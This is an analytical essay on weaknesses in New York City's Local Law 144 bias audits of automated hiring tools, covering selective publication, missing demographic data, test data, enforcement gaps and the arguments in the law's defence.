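Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, since an applicant could use them in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit could cost much more. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and never posted it. This suggests, but does not prove, that employers publish selectively.

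### Missing applicants and invented data

Groves and colleagues found that auditors often had trouble getting data, because the employer has the legal duty but the software vendor holds the records. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, as in the national population. The city forbids auditors to use inferred data, but interviewees said that people still guessed applicants' race and sex from their names. One auditor said that it would be easy to choose records that gave "stellar results".

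Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Auditors must report the number of these applicants but leave them out of the ratios.

This can make a large difference. Suppose 300 men apply and 120 pass, while 200 women apply and 72 pass. Another 50 applicants do not state their sex. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* passed, and *x* other applicants did not state their sex, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). For women, the range is 28.8% to 48.8%. The table gives some possibilities.

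| Who the 50 missing applicants are | Women's rate | Men's rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 36% | 40% | 0.90 |
| 50 women, none of whom passed | 28.8% | 40% | 0.72 |
| 20 women, none of whom passed, and 30 men, 12 of whom passed | 32.7% | 40% | 0.82 |
| 35 women who failed and 15 men who passed | 30.6% | 42.9% | 0.71 |

Gerchick and colleagues applied this formula to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if every missing applicant belonged to the group in question. The figure was 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. The researchers consider the first assumption unlikely, so 70% is not an estimate of how many ratios are really too low. It does mean that, for most of the published ratios, a true ratio below 0.8 cannot be ruled out.

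They recommend that auditors also report how many of the missing applicants the tool passed. If 15 of the 50 passed, the second row of the table would be impossible, and even if all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.87. But the last row would still be possible, so the extra figure would help only partly.

Some audits used test data instead of records of real applicants. The city allows this when there are too few real records for a statistically significant result, and it sets no requirements for the test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so the audit could hardly show how the tool treats people.

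Employers may also share an audit based on pooled records. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include some of the same results. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

### A measure far from actual use

For scoring tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer with thousands of applicants may invite only a small fraction of them. Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply, and 150 of each score above the median. The audit's impact ratio is 1. If the employer invites the 60 applicants with the highest scores, and 45 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33 that would not appear in the published audit.

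Auditors calculated the ratio differently because they chose the comparison group in different ways. Under the city's definition, the highest group's rate is the denominator, so the ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1.

Despite these weaknesses, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. Employers and vendors therefore did not hide every bad result. The 53% figure is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 in the earlier study, because one audit can contain many ratios and counts if any of them is low.

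### Enforcement that waits for complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the agency.

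Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They say the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and publication. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits and produced the HireVue reports with repeated results, so they have an interest in how the law works.

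The Comptroller's auditors did not establish that all 17 were violations. The 32 companies were also unusual in that they had all published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the agency checked published audits poorly, but not how many employers ignored the law altogether.

Wright and colleagues say the agency has no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows enforcement without a complaint. The law's text seems to support the Comptroller, since it lets the city go to court to correct violations and never mentions complaints. However, it does not specify any powers of inspection.

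The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and consult the city's technical experts. It declined to look for violations without a complaint or to fully investigate those the auditors had pointed out. Better handling of complaints will not help much if applicants do not know that a tool scored them.

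The City Council passed a related law in December 2025, *Local Law 25* (2026), which only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and does not change the rules for other employers. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's findings as the Local Law 144 development employers needed to know about.

### Which faults would recur elsewhere

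The definition is mainly a fault of this law. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. The EU's AI Act is closer to this because its coverage depends on a tool's intended purpose. But the Act has exceptions too, and any law that covers only some tools needs someone to decide which ones. New York's mistake was to let employers decide without requiring them to report the decision to anyone.

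The agency could also avoid relying on complaints. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. The agency could then see which registrations had expired, and applicants would not have to search for reports. In the Cornell study, students clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for one. A register would not reveal employers that wrongly claim to be exempt, so the agency would still need to inspect some unregistered employers.

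Legislators could replace the median with the cut-off each employer uses. Replacing the impact ratio would be harder, because fairness measures conflict with one another and employers lack the data on rejected applicants needed to test error rates.

Weak data would affect almost any audit requirement. Applicants may not want to state their race, small groups give unstable results, and the company with the legal duty often has to ask another company for the records. New York made this worse by setting no requirements for test data, but stricter rules would not produce the missing information. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate these audits and report difficulties with data, demographic coverage and metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write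 that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They regard these as problems for AI audits in general.

Any law that makes companies publish evidence against themselves also gives them a reason to avoid finding it. Legislators could ban the use of published audits in court, but this would take evidence away from the applicants the law is supposed to protect. Requiring employers to send every completed audit to the regulator seems better, particularly if the auditor has to send a copy too.

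### The case for the law

Before 2023 there was no public record of how commercial hiring tools treated different groups, and hardly any market for auditing them. By late 2024 there were 116 published audits by at least 11 organisations. Much of the criticism of the law is possible only because these audits exist. One auditor described the law as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better.

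Some auditors also saw changes inside companies. One said the audits had got clients to think about responsible AI, and others used the law to persuade clients to improve how they managed data. Auditors earn money from such work, so they may overestimate its value, but most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed also criticised the law freely. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. One employer told them it had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in New York. That removes the software's bias, but applicants may then be assessed by recruiters whose own bias nobody measures.

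The defence is convincing about learning, because legislators elsewhere now know they need a clear scope, a central register and rules for missing data. It is less convincing about the audits themselves, because a poor audit can mislead people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not even give the number of applicants in each group.

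The record is also too patchy to show whether tools have become fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to reuse data from the same period. Some employers and auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier results would have disappeared if the researchers had not saved copies. Without version numbers, it was hard to tell whether a ratio differed because the tool had changed or only because different people had applied.
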